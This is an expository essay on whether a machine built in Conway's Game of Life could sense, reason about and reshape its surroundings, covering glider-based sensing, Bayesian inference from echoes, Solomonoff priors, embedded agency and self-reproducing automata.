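A large enough random grid in Life will contain an AI, if some program is an AI. Some people infer this from the fact that Life is Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program, but that is only a small part of the reason. A large enough random grid contains every finite pattern, whatever the rule. Even in a world whose cells never changed, coin flips would somewhere produce the exact pattern of cells that makes up Rendell's machine. Turing-completeness adds that in Life such a pattern can run programs.

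The trouble is that the grid must be enormous. Cunningham estimates, in the comments on Flint's post, that 10^60 random cells can be expected to contain a given pattern only if the pattern has no more than about 199 cells. Squaring the number of cells in the grid only doubles this limit, to the 398 that Cunningham gives for 10^120 cells. Rendell's first machine fills a box of 2.72 million cells, so we would need about 10^819,000 random cells to expect one copy.

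Other designs would also work, which improves the odds. But for us to expect one among 10^60 cells, there would have to be as many working designs as if only 199 cells in the box were fixed and the rest could be either on or off. Starting with fewer cells on also helps, because the machine is mostly empty space. Even at the best density for this purpose, with 1.3 percent of cells on, the grid would need about 10^84,000 cells.

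A machine that appeared by chance would have random cells right next to it. Cunningham suggested that it would need a buffer against gliders, perhaps a border a million cells thick with sparsely scattered blocks. Around the billion-cell machine that Flint imagined, this border would contain about four trillion cells, nearly all of them off, so coin flips are far less likely to produce the border than the machine.

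Evolution could do better than chance, because chance would have to supply only the first replicator. Rendell reports an argument from *Winning Ways* that a large enough random universe will inevitably contain replicators, and that with enough room several will appear, compete and evolve. Known replicator designs, however, are enormous. Adam Goucher's universal constructor, which he designed to be able to build itself, covers 84,600 by 73,400 cells, more than 2,000 times the area of Rendell's first machine.

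To evolve, the replicators would have to survive among the debris and sometimes make altered copies that still work and pass on the change. Turing-completeness doesn't guarantee any of this, and these machines are so fragile that most changes would break them. But nobody has ruled out a much smaller and tougher replicator, one that fits into 199 cells or that forms while the random grid is still active. If one exists, we can infer little from the odds against a complete computer at generation 0 about what a grid of 10^60 cells might eventually contain.

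## Sensing: how a pattern can learn what lies around it

Rendell's machines work because the builder leaves the cells around them empty. A machine that has to interact with its surroundings needs to find out what they contain, and Life has no equivalent of sight. In our world, light bounces off the objects in a room, so an eye can detect them just by receiving that light. A block in Life sends out nothing, because the off cells that touch it have at most two on neighbours and so stay off, and cells further away have no neighbours in the block. A blinker keeps changing, but it also affects only the cells around it. Once a region has settled into ash, a machine can't find out what is inside by watching the region's edge, however long it watches.

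Under Schaeffer's rule, the contents of a region fly out by themselves, but in Life the machine has to send something in. The smallest thing that can cross empty space is a glider. Cornu and Hilhorst report that most objects in ash belong to a dozen or so types that are two to five cells across. The glider is therefore about as big as the object it hits, and the collision can disturb that object.

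### Pinging

The simplest proposed sensor fires a glider along a lane and waits for one to come back. A contributor called itaibn named this "pinging" in the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*. A glider takes four generations to move one cell diagonally, so each cell of distance adds eight generations to the round trip. If a glider returns T generations after the launch, the object was about T/8 diagonal cells away, or slightly less because the collision also takes time.

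The echo shows where something was, but not what it was or whether it is still there. Echoes are also rare. In itaibn's first trial, gliders fired one at a time cut a path about 460 cells long through random debris, and only two came back along it. In later tests, clearing a path took roughly 20 gliders per cell. At that rate, the first trial would have produced about one echo for every 4,600 gliders. Other gliders came back slightly off the lane and left new debris in the part of the path already cleared.

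The result is harder to interpret when no glider comes back. itaibn took repeated silence as a sign of an eater or a crystal, a regular structure that grows towards the gun as gliders strike it. But the lane may also be empty, or the glider may have hit a lone block. According to another contributor to the thread, no collision between one glider and one block sends out a glider, so the first ping never produces an echo from a lone block, one of the most common objects in ash. An echo can also leave sideways, since a boat, a toad or an eater can turn a glider through 90 degrees, as the Life Lexicon's entry *Turner* shows. A receiver off to the side could use such an echo, because the echo's lane crosses the outgoing lane at only one point, but the machine would need receivers on many lanes.

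The result also depends on where the glider strikes. LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects* lists the outcomes for a bi-block, a pair of blocks side by side. A glider in one lane leaves a blinker, a glider in another removes one block without touching the other, and gliders in two different lanes produce the same group of four beehives. Only two of the first dozen outcomes listed include an outgoing glider.

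A machine can more easily confirm that a lane is empty. If it has a receiver at the far end, a glider that arrives on time shows that nothing was in the way, without disturbing anything. More elaborate tests, such as the repeated spark tests proposed for clearing ash, are meant to return a glider only if a particular spot is empty, but some arrangements of debris would emit a false return glider when the test disturbs them.

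### Losing the object by measuring it

Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight possibilities, so a machine needs at least four answers to tell a dozen types of object apart. But the first glider to hit the object changes it, so the second glider hits a different pattern. Two different objects can also leave identical remains, which no later probe can tell apart.

Flipping a single cell is often enough to change an object, and a glider is a much cruder instrument than a single flip. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, flipped single cells in and around the nine patterns that make up 99 percent of the objects in ash. For a block, 28 of these flips have a permanent effect. Eight turn it into a beehive, four into a boat, and the other 16 lead to empty space or something more complicated. In their simplest model, which keeps flipping cells at random,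 the patterns that last longest eventually leave the set of nine. About 64 percent become something more complicated and 36 percent disappear.

The disturbance can also spread. The physicist Michael Creutz dropped gliders one at a time onto settled Life grids and timed the resulting disturbances, which he called avalanches. *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality* reports 25,000 avalanches on a grid 512 cells wide and 6,000 on one twice as wide. Creutz saw "a hint of a power law", which would mean that avalanches have no typical duration and that a few last extremely long, but he called the question controversial. According to *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse* (2014), later studies generally concluded that Life is slightly subcritical, meaning that disturbances can travel far but eventually die out.

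A probe may turn one unknown object into a larger unknown area. In the comments on Flint's post, Gurkenglas suggested that a machine could use spaceships as sensors to tell the remaining objects apart. Cunningham replied that a sensor that hits something unexpected creates more chaos to clear up.

Measurement works much better when the possible results are known in advance. Each OTCA metapixel uses a small memory unit, described in the Life Lexicon's entry *Honey bit*, to record whether a neighbour is present. A beehive stands for 0, and an incoming glider turns it into a block and a pond, which stand for 1. Reading the unit is safe because its designer worked out what happens in both cases. Random ash has no known set of possible results, so the machine would have to infer what was probably there from a history of echoes.

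### Watching for things that move

Some devices can detect a moving object without disturbing it. Bill Gosper called them Heisenburps, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and David Bell built the first in 1992, according to LifeWiki's *Heisenburp*. In one that Brice Due found in 2007, a glider flies unharmed through a pair of oscillating patterns, and a second glider then emerges behind it. Greene (2005) warns in *2c/3 transceiver, Mark Minus One* that devices of this type "fail catastrophically" unless the glider arrives at the right moment in their cycle. He proposed a stable alternative that absorbs a glider at any time and emits an identical one on the same path with the same timing. Either device works only if the glider arrives on the expected lane, so neither can detect a stationary block.

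A beacon is a distant pattern that keeps firing gliders at the machine, where an eater absorbs them. Gliders arriving on time show that the beacon is intact and their path is clear. If one glider is missing and the rest follow normally, something probably crossed the path. If the stream stops for good, either the beacon has broken or debris is blocking the path, and the machine needs another beacon to distinguish the two. The missing gliders don't show what caused the damage either.

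A stream with one glider every 30 generations also makes a good tripwire. A single glider can't slip through it at a right angle, because then a whole stream with the same timing could too, and two such streams can't cross without a collision. But the collision may leave debris that cuts the stream, so the alarm may work only once. The machine must also clear the lane before it can set up a beacon or a tripwire, so both are better for guarding territory the machine already holds than for exploring beyond it.

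### How fast news can travel

Because Life's rule looks only at touching cells, no influence can travel faster than one cell per generation in any direction, diagonals included. Enthusiasts call this the speed of light, or c. Influences can reach it only through cells that already contain a suitable pattern. Anything that starts as a finite pattern and moves into empty space is slower. Conway proved this in 1970, and *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) reproduces his proof, which needs only a few cells:

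```
 B V X
 J C U
 . K D
```

Suppose that in generation 0 every on cell lies on the diagonal line through B, C and D, or below and to the left of it. X can be on in generation 2 only if three of its neighbours are on in generation 1, and only C, U and V could be on by then. U can turn on only if C, D and K were on in generation 0, and V only if B, C and J were. But then C had at least four on neighbours in generation 0 (B, D, J and K) and died, so X stays off.

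The pattern's edge can therefore advance by at most one diagonal line every two generations. A diagonal step of one cell crosses two of these lines and takes at least four generations, while a step straight up takes at least two. In general, a pattern needs at least 2(m + n) generations to move m cells across and n cells up through empty space. LifeWiki gives the same limit for spaceships in any direction. The diagonal limit depends on cells dying of overcrowding. Alexander's argument in *Two Forbidden Directions* uses only the minimum numbers of neighbours for birth and survival, so it rules out only diagonal speeds above a third of a cell per generation.

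The glider moves exactly at the diagonal limit, so nothing can outrun it through empty space. A faster warning needs a wire, a prepared track of cells that carries a signal and is intact again afterwards. In 2003, Jason Summers built a telegraph that sends signals at the speed of light along a chain of beehives. It occupies 9,108 by 3,469 cells and sends one bit every 1,440 generations, according to LifeWiki's *Telegraph*. Each signal destroys a short piece of the wire at both ends, and the machinery then rebuilds it. Adam Goucher's 2010 version uses only stable parts and responds to a single glider, but it takes 91,080 generations per bit. Its transmitter and receiver are each more than 5,000 cells on a side, according to the Life Lexicon's entry *Lightspeed wire*. The device Greene described in 2005 carries signals diagonally.

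| | Straight, cells per generation | Diagonal, cells per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit through occupied cells | 1 | 1 |
| Upper limit into empty space | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Glider | – | 1/4 |
| Lightweight spaceship | 1/2 | – |
| Summers's telegraph | 1 | 1/2, using two straight legs |
| Greene's track | – | 2/3 |

### Warning posts and empty margins

The commenter chasmani objected to Flint that information in Life travels no faster than a glider, so a machine could not sense a glider in time to build anything in front of it. This is correct for a machine that relies on gliders for information. A glider that starts d cells away along a diagonal arrives after 4d generations, while a probe sent that far and back takes 8d. If the machine launches its probe when the glider starts, the two meet halfway after 2d generations. Any echo then gets back after 4d, when the glider would have arrived.

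Suppose a warning post d cells away detects the glider as it passes and signals the machine along a wire. The glider takes 4d generations to arrive. A signal on Greene's track takes 1.5d, which leaves the machine 2.5d generations to respond. The telegraph has to go round a corner and takes 2d, which leaves 2d. A lightweight spaceship coming straight along a row takes 2d generations and the telegraph signal takes d, which leaves only d. A machine that needs R generations to respond needs posts 0.4R, 0.5R or R cells away in these three cases, respectively. R includes the delays in detecting the threat and in encoding and decoding the message.

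One step of Rendell's first Turing machine takes 11,040 generations, so a response that took one step would need posts between about 4,400 and 11,000 cells away. The hypothetical machine with 10^20 gates might take up to 4 × 10^19 generations to make a decision, so its posts might have to be as far as 4 × 10^19 cells away, two fifths of the width of Flint's corner. That would fit, but a machine that responded to common threats with fixed reflexes instead of full decisions would need far less room.

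An empty margin without posts gives the machine time but no warning. Nothing from outside can cross a margin of m cells in less than 2m generations, so a margin of 2 × 10^19 cells would let the machine make one of its slow decisions before anything arrived. After that, threats could keep arriving without warning. Wires across the margin would restore the warning, but threats could damage them, so the machine would need spares.

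### The photon reply

Flint accepted chasmani's point about speed but replied that we face the same problem. Signals in our brains travel far more slowly than photons, so we can't prepare for each photon before it hits us. We still learn about the world by taking net measurements of large numbers of them. Photons do disrupt structures that are only one or two orders of magnitude larger than themselves, such as a tiny quantum computer made of individual atoms. Flint thought people who build in Life naturally start at this microscopic scale because they have no large building blocks.

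A glider is three cells wide, so his comparison would make anything up to about 300 cells wide vulnerable. Rendell's memory cells, spaced 134 cells apart, are in this range. Rendell's first whole machine is wider than that, at about 1,700 cells, but one glider in the wrong place can still wreck it. A large body survives such hits only if the damage stays local, spare parts take over and something repairs the broken ones.

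A rough calculation shows how many spares this would take. Suppose that repairs keep each copy of a part working 99 percent of the time, that copies fail independently, and that the parts which count votes are reliable. At any given moment, a majority of n copies is out of action with a probability of at most

(2√(0.01 × 0.99))^n ≈ 0.199^n

For a machine with 10^20 parts that has to run for 10^60 generations, 117 copies of each part keep the total chance of a failed vote below 1 percent. Flint's corner has plenty of room for these copies.

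The difficult assumption is that the copies fail independently. For that, they have to be further apart than a disturbance is likely to spread, and the gap needed depends on whether Life is subcritical. If the chance of a disturbance spreading L cells falls as e^(−L/ξ), where ξ is a characteristic distance, a gap of about 190ξ brings it down to around 10^−82. If avalanches followed a true power law instead, the gap would have to be far larger. The studies also concern ash, and disturbances may be worse in machinery, because a gun that keeps firing into debris can feed a disturbance that would otherwise have died out. Voting doesn't clear away debris, so the machine would have to do that and rebuild the part while more gliders were arriving.

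*Life inside the game of life* mentions an old proposal to reduce the number of hits by surrounding the machine with a field of widely spaced blocks. Most collisions with a glider move or destroy the block, and none sends out another glider, so the field absorbs at least a few stray gliders before it begins to fail. The field might also serve as a crude sensor. The machine knows where each block should be, so it could count the missing ones on each side and estimate where the gliders are coming from. If the hits are independent, 10,000 of them are enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 1 percent.

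However, an eye like this can see only regions that are still active. Settled ash emits no gliders, so the machine has to send out its own, and each one changes whatever it hits. By destroying many samples, the machine could learn how dense ash is and which objects are common in it, but not which object its next glider would hit.

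## Forming hypotheses from inside the world

A machine with working sensors still has to turn their readings into beliefs. It might not know what the cells around it contain, what rule the grid follows, or where it is and which cells it consists of. In Flint's version of the control question, the designer knows that the rule is Life's and can build the machine accordingly, so the main unknown is what the surroundings contain.

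### What one ping is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how to make the best use of an echo. Suppose the machine starts with a probability P(k) for each possible object k, and knows how likely each object is to lead to an observation o. Its new probability for k is then

P(k | o) = P(o | k) P(k) / Σ_j P(o | j) P(j)

The starting probabilities can come from counts of ash. Catagolue, an online census of Life, has recorded almost 7 quadrillion objects from about 319 trillion random 16-by-16-cell patches. Blocks make up 30.9 percent of them, according to LifeWiki's *Block*. LifeWiki's *OCA:Pedestrian Life/List of common objects* compares a slightly different rule with Life, and its figures imply that 28.7 percent of objects in Life are blinkers and 16.4 percent are beehives.

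The machine also needs an estimate of how often a glider will hit something. Dividing LifeWiki's density of on cells by the average size of an object gives about 0.0065 objects per cell of ash. A glider hits a block if it comes along any of 12 neighbouring lanes, and other common objects are about as wide. Each diagonal step therefore brings about 12 new positions within reach, and the chance of a hit is about 12 × 0.0065, or 8 percent. On average, a glider gets about 13 cells into ash before it hits something, and it has roughly an even chance of getting through the first nine.

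Now suppose the machine fires one glider into a nine-cell stretch of unexplored lane. The following assumptions keep the calculation short:

- The stretch contains at most one object, which is a block, a blinker or a beehive.
- The glider is equally likely to hit the object in any of the possible ways.
- If a collision sends out gliders in any direction, the machine's receivers catch at least one of them.
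- The machine has no receiver at the far end, and nothing comes back from beyond the stretch.

The chance of an echo follows from LifeWiki's list of collisions. None of the 12 block collisions sends out a glider. One of the 12 blinker collisions produces a pattern that emits two gliders, according to LifeWiki's *List of common evolutionary sequences*. Another starts a reaction that lasts 2,602 generations and almost certainly emits gliders too. Of the 13 beehive collisions, two produce the R-pentomino, a long-lived pattern that emits six gliders, and one leads to a Herschel, which also emits gliders.

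| Contents before the ping | Starting probability | Chance of an echo | After an echo | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| Block | 20% | 0 | 0% | 21% |
| Blinker | 19% | 2/12 | 56% | 17% |
| Beehive | 11% | 3/13 | 44% | 9% |

An echo rules out both an empty stretch and a block, but fewer than 6 percent of pings produce an echo. Silence changes the probabilities very little. An empty stretch and a block both always produce silence, so the odds between those two stay at exactly 5 to 2. The machine starts with 1.77 bits of uncertainty about the stretch, and a ping removes 0.11 bits on average.

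The table covers only what was in the stretch before the ping, but the glider destroys half the blocks it hits, a quarter of the blinkers and four in 13 of the beehives, all without an echo. Including these cases, the chance that the stretch is empty after a silent ping is 72 percent. Most of the increase from 50 percent comes from the glider destroying objects, and only a little from what the machine learns about them. Before the next ping, the machine has to work out a probability for everything the first one might have left behind, such as a shifted block, a group of four beehives or a larger patch of debris.

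A rare object can be easier to recognise than a common one. The long boat, a still life of seven cells, is about a hundredth as common as the block, but it is the only object for which LifeWiki lists a glider returning on the lane it came in on. This happens on one of the 15 lanes that approach the long boat from the side. A quick, clean echo on the same lane would be good evidence of a long boat, even though blocks are far more common, because a block can't produce an echo at all.

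The starting probabilities are less certain than they seem from the trillions of samples, because Catagolue's small patches have empty space around them, unlike most of Flint's grid. Achim Flammenkamp's older census is a closer match. LifeWiki's *Common* reports that he filled 1.8 million whole grids of 2,048 by 2,048 cells at random. Blinkers slightly outnumbered blocks in his census. Objects also occur in groups. About 32 percent of beehives form in sets of four, according to LifeWiki's *Beehive*, so a machine that identifies one beehive should think others nearby are more likely than it would from the overall density alone.

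### Does the machine have to learn anything?

The designer can calculate all these probabilities before generation 0. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Flint's post that the rule and the distribution of the surroundings are both simple and known. She argued that a pattern can therefore pass the control question without being an AI, since an AI should also have to learn the rule or detect patterns in its surroundings. itaibn, who had proposed pinging years earlier, argued similarly that finding a strategy for clearing debris may take great intelligence, but the designer can then hard-code it. Flint replied that matter is spread roughly evenly through our universe too, yet starting small and rearranging the cosmos seems to take something like an AI.

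Even a hard-coded machine would have to calculate its probabilities as it went along, because a table with a row for each sequence of 133 echoes and silences would have about 10^40 rows, roughly the number of cells in Flint's corner. But Kosoy's objection doesn't depend on a table, because the designer can supply the formula for the calculation. And since coin flips set the cells independently, nothing the machine discovers in one region adds to what the designer already knew about a distant one.

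Kosoy's amendment is to draw the surroundings from something like the Solomonoff prior, a probability distribution that favours whatever a short program can produce. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains how Ray Solomonoff defined it in 1964. First, fix a universal Turing machine U. Each possible environment is a Turing machine M that prints a string of bits and can't go back to change them. If it takes ⟨M⟩ bits to specify M to U, then M has the probability

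P(M) = 2^(−⟨M⟩)

U has to be chosen so that these probabilities add up to 1. The probability that the output starts with a particular string is the sum of P(M) over every M whose output starts that way. To predict the next bit, a Solomonoff inductor discards every M whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. The probability it assigns to a 1 is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to machines that print 1 next. If only two machines are left, one of 100 bits and one of 120, the shorter is 2^20 (about a million) times as probable as the longer.

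This applies to a grid if the cells outside the corner are numbered in a fixed order and each bit gives one cell's starting state. If a 100-bit program prints only 0s, the surroundings are empty with a probability of at least 2^−100. If a coin flip set each cell instead, the probability would be about 2^−(10^60). Other short programs print stripes, lattices of blocks or repeating tiles, and a machine that recognises such a pattern in one place can predict what lies further out. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable distribution. No machine can carry out the full calculation, because no program can work out in general what every other program will print.

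The amendment also makes some dangerous surroundings much more likely. Coin flips would almost never fill the grid with closely packed eaters, but a short program can. If such a program has a probability above 1 percent and produces surroundings that no machine can get through, then no machine can succeed in 99 percent of surroundings. The program's probability depends on the choice of U, since a program can be short for one universal machine and long for another. Rivals also become more likely, because their probability now depends on the length of their description, not on how many cells they cover. If the design of the corner fits into a million bits, Kennaway's rotated duplicate has a probability of very roughly 2^−1,000,000, which is still negligible but far higher than the 2^−(10^60) it has under coin flips.

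Kosoy also suggested that the machine might have to learn the rule. It can't start out knowing nothing about the rule, because its gates and guns work only under rules very similar to the one they were designed for. Pedestrian Life, the rule in LifeWiki's comparison, is one such rule. Its only difference from Life is that an off cell with eight on neighbours also turns on. If that situation never arises inside a machine, the machine runs identically under both rules and can't tell them apart by watching its own parts.

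The machine could still tell Life from Pedestrian Life by examining ash. Blinkers make up 28.7 percent of objects in Life but only 12.9 percent in Pedestrian Life. Suppose the true rule is Life, and the machine starts with even odds between the two rules and records only whether each object is a blinker. Each object then provides 0.126 bits of evidence on average, so about 80 independent objects would bring the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favor of Life. But identifying those objects would take far more than 80 pings.

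### Which cells are the sensor?

Even if the machine knows the rule and the exact starting state of the whole grid, and can calculate everything that follows, it can't predict its next sensor reading. Its theory specifies which cells are on at each generation, but its data are a string such as 0110, and nothing in the theory connects the two.

A bridge hypothesis connects an agent's theory of its world to the agent's own readings. Rob Bensinger, whose posts appear in the forum entry *naturalized induction*, illustrates this with an agent called Cai that lives in a cellular world. If that world is Life, one of Cai's bridge hypotheses might be "My next reading is 1 if a glider enters the box at row r and column c before generation t." Cai has to combine a theory of the grid with a bridge hypothesis to predict anything. It can test only the two together, because a wrong prediction could come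 from either.

The bridge can take more bits to specify than the physics. There are 2^18 two-state rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on, so picking out Life takes 18 bits. Specifying one cell in a grid of 10^60 cells takes about 199 bits, and specifying one of 10^60 generations takes another 199. Cai also has to specify which arrangement of cells counts as a 1. A simplicity prior helps because, without one, Cai could make any theory of the grid fit the readings by adding a complicated enough bridge. A bridge that lists the past readings fits them perfectly, but it is as long as the list and predicts nothing.

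Suppose the grid contains two copies of Cai with the same memory and the same readings so far. Both can have the same correct theory of the grid, including a complete account of both copies, but neither can work out which one it is. Each can find out from its next reading only if their surroundings differ in a way that affects that reading.

Solomonoff's programs already contain a kind of bridge, since a program that simulates a Life grid and prints sensor readings must include instructions for extracting those readings from the grid. But Solomonoff's inductor is outside the environment and only receives bits from it. One of its programs might simulate a grid containing a pattern that does exactly what the inductor does, yet nothing in the setup identifies that pattern as the inductor. This matters for a machine built in the grid when a glider is heading for its memory. If the machine doesn't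 identify the pattern as itself, it can predict that the pattern will break and still expect its own readings to continue as usual.

Soares uses the name naturalised induction for the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and computes it. He lists three open questions:

- *Which worlds are possible?* They should be worlds that contain the learner's algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain one.
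- *How should the learner be scored?* The world can change the learner's internals, and the boundary between them can move. It is also unclear whether the learner should score better for building new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict.
- *What is the prior?* It should favour simple worlds, but simplicity is hard to define without first settling what kind of thing a possible world is.

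Life makes parts of this easier because a possible world is a rule plus a starting grid, so the candidates have a known form. It is still hard to say when a grid contains a given algorithm. Rendell's Turing machine clearly contains its program, but only if we read particular groups of gliders as symbols. With a contrived enough reading, almost any busy patch of cells could count as running almost any program.

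Soares also shows that limiting the inductor to a manageable list of worlds doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the inductor considers only programs shorter than some length that take at most t steps between readings. Running them all takes the inductor more than t steps, so any world that contains it must also take more than t steps between readings. No such world is on the list, so the inductor gives zero probability to its own existence. In Life, a program for the true world could be short if the starting grid were simple, but a machine inside the grid couldn't run it cell by cell quickly enough. The machine would have to reason about the consequences of a theory without calculating them, which Soares calls logically uncertain reasoning.

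*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such obstacles, likewise stresses that an embedded agent's models must fit inside the world they describe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy linked embedded agency to non-realizability, where the true world is not among the hypotheses a learner can consider. Such a learner needs hypotheses that are useful though incomplete, like a theory of how dense the ash is and how often each object occurs.

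When Soares posted about his report on LessWrong under the name So8res (2015), a reader questioned whether embedding needs special treatment. The reader asked why facts about the agent's hardware couldn't simply be part of its observations, with sensors detecting how hot the hardware gets, for example. A Life machine could similarly use beacons and receivers to monitor its own guns and memory, which would help it find damage. But each new reading needs its own bridge, and a stray glider can damage the new sensor as easily as the old one.

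### How much a machine can know about itself

A machine of n cells has at most 2^n states. The machine and m cells outside it can together be in 2^(n + m) states, so on average each state of the machine corresponds to 2^m states of the whole region. The machine therefore can't always store a complete cell-by-cell record of itself and those outside cells. Even a complete record of the machine alone would use all n cells and leave none to do anything with the record.

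In practice the limit is much stricter, because Rendell's memory cells take up about 2,200 cells of the grid for each bit they store. If they filled Flint's entire corner, they would hold about 4.5 × 10^36 bits. The density of ash allows at most 0.19 bits per cell, so the machine could store the exact contents of 2.3 × 10^37 cells, an ash field about 1/430 the size of its own body.

These limits apply to worlds in which any arrangement of cells is possible. If the world is compressible, a small machine can store a complete description of a much larger region. One short instruction can describe an empty region of any size, and a list of objects and their positions can describe a mostly empty one. The machine's design can be compressible too. An array of a trillion identical memory cells can be described by one cell and the number of copies, so a large, regular machine can keep its own blueprint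 in a tiny part of its memory. But it can't always store its complete current state, because that includes the contents of its memory, which may not be compressible.

David Wolpert proved a different kind of limit in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), which holds however much memory a machine has. He models an inference device as having a setup, which includes the question put to it, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if every yes-or-no question about that quantity has a setup that guarantees the right conclusion in every possible history of the world where the device has that setup.

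Wolpert showed that no device can infer everything, and the proof needs only one question. Suppose a device in Life gives its conclusion through the state of an output cell at generation t, where on means yes and off means no. The question is whether that cell will be off at generation t. If the cell is on, the answer is yes, which is wrong. If the cell is off, the answer is no, which is also wrong. No setup can produce the right answer, so the device can't infer its own conclusion.

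The theorem extends to two devices whose setups can be chosen independently. If each could infer the other's conclusion, the first device would have a setup that made its answer match the second's, and the second would have a setup that made its answer the opposite of the first's. Both setups could occur in the same world, but then the two answers would have to be both the same and different. So at least one device can't infer the other's conclusion. Flint's machine and an equally capable machine therefore could not both predict each other perfectly.

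The theorem still allows a machine to have most useful knowledge. The machine can correctly answer questions about other cells, and one device can infer another's conclusion as long as the second can't also infer the first's. A machine can also predict its own output and report the prediction through a different cell, because the contradiction arises only when a question is about the same cell that gives the answer. Wolpert's proof also doesn't prevent a machine from having a complete and accurate blueprint of itself, which it would need to repair its parts or build a copy.

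## Constructing, moving and self-reproducing

A machine with a complete blueprint of itself still needs equipment to build from it. A complete blueprint also seems impossible if it is part of the machine, because it would have to show a machine with a blueprint inside, which would have to show another blueprint, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this puzzle in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for the book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

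### A description with two uses

Von Neumann's design consists of three machines and a tape. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X. The copier, B, duplicates a description without carrying it out. The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order:

1. B turns φ(X) into three copies of φ(X).
2. A builds X and uses up one copy.
3. C attaches another copy to X and cuts them loose. The parent keeps the last copy.

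Now let X be A + B + C. The process starts with (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) and ends with two of these. (In von Neumann's own version B makes only two copies, which leaves the parent without a tape. Burks added that a third copy fixes this.)

The tape describes only A, B and C, not itself, so it doesn't require an endless series of blueprints. The offspring gets its tape from B, which can copy any string of symbols without a description of it. Von Neumann defined all three machines for an arbitrary X before he substituted them for X, so the argument isn't circular either.

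He also considered a machine that would inspect an object and copy it directly. But a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones the inspector has already listed, whereas a tape can be read from one end to the other. In Life, gliders sent to inspect a working machine would also damage it.

If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine, every copy comes with its own D. D could be an agent's sensors and program. A random change in the description of D produces offspring with an altered D, and they pass the change on. A change in the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. Von Neumann thought that the ability to pass on changes could distinguish real self-reproduction from the growth of a crystal. A learning agent stores what it has learned in its memory, not in the description of how to build it, so its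 offspring will start without that knowledge unless the agent writes it on the tape.

### Twenty-nine states, eight states and a loop

In von Neumann's automaton, described in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), each cell has four neighbours and 29 possible states. One state is blank. Sixteen belong to wires, which come in two types, point in four directions and either carry a pulse or don't. Four belong to junctions, which join and split signals. The remaining eight are intermediate states that occur as a blank cell becomes a wire or a junction. A machine builds by sending pulses down an arm to turn the blank cells at its end into working parts. Other pulses turn parts back into blank cells.

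Von Neumann left the manuscript unfinished, and Burks completed it. William Buckley published a full replicator for the 29-state rule in 2008. It has a body of 18,589 cells and a tape of 294,844, and takes about 2.6 × 10^11 generations to copy itself.

Edgar Codd reduced the number of cell states to eight. His machine reads its tape with one arm, extends another into an empty area and sweeps it back and forth, setting each cell to the required state. It then sends in a starting signal and withdraws the arm. Langton (1984) wrote in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* that Codd's machine was still about as complicated as a digital computer, and he wanted to know how simple a self-reproducing pattern could be.

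Sometimes a pattern is copied only because the rule copies every pattern. Under one such rule, a cell turns on if an odd number of cells among itself and its four neighbours are on. A single on cell becomes five separate on cells after two generations. The rule copies larger patterns the same way, but over more generations. Rendell's first Turing machine, which is 1,700 cells wide, would become five exact copies of itself after 2,048 generations, even though it could not run under this rule.

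Researchers had tried to exclude such cases by requiring a replicator to be a universal constructor. Langton objected that no known living thing meets this requirement. He asked instead that the pattern should direct the copying, with only some help from the rule, and that it should use its stored information in both of von Neumann's ways, as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. This loop meets his standard:

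```
  x x x x x x x x
x . F o . L o . L x
x o x x x x x x o x
x F x         x . x
x . x         x . x
x o x         x . x
x F x         x . x
x . x x x x x x . x x x x x
x o F . o F . o F . . . . . x
  x x x x x x x x x x x x x
```

Each x is a wall cell, and the dots between the walls form a channel. Eight signals, marked F and L, circulate in the channel, each followed by an o that marks its tail. Every signal splits in two at the bottom right, where the arm leaves the loop. One copy continues round the loop and the other travels down the arm. At the end of the arm, each of the six F signals lengthens it by one cell, and the two L signals together turn it left. One lap therefore builds one side and one corner, and after four laps the arm has closed into a new loop. The signals already inside become its program. The loops then separate, and after 151 generations there is an exact copy of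 the original.

Langton had to change Codd's rule to make a loop that reproduces itself. Codd's instruction for lengthening a channel takes up six cells and adds only one, so a loop could never hold the program for another loop of its own size. Under Langton's rule, a single signal lengthens the channel by one cell. Byl, in *Self-Reproduction in Small Cellular Automata*, found much simpler structures that also meet Langton's criteria.

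The self-published essay *Zero-Cell/Zero-Residue* takes this approach to an extreme. Its claimed universal constructor has a 12-cell tape and no other permanent parts, and it copies itself in 27 generations. One of its instructions releases a moving cell that leaves a whole new tape behind it. The essay attributes the complexity to the rule and the tape instead of a body. The rule has 15 states and eight neighbours, so a full table of it has 15^9 entries, or about 38 billion, compared with 512 for Life.

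We can't tell from the size of the rule table how much credit the pattern deserves, though. Codd's and Langton's tables both have 8^5 (32,768) entries, and Langton made copying easier just by changing some of them. Trivial and non-trivial copying differ by degree, and Langton's loop is somewhere in the middle. For building an agent, the loop's more serious limitation is that it carries no other machinery and can only make more loops. Genuine self-reproduction may not require universal construction, but a machine that also has to build sensors, guns and memory needs something close to it.

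### Building with gliders

Life has no states set aside for wires or arms, so its machines build with collisions. Soon after Gosper found his glider gun in 1970, Conway worked out a proof that fleets of gliders aimed at a distant object could turn it into complex circuitry. Only an outline of the proof ever appeared in print, in *Winning Ways* (1982). Some of his recipes needed several gliders to arrive with exact timing. Most later machines use an easier method, the slow salvo. *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014) traces its history.

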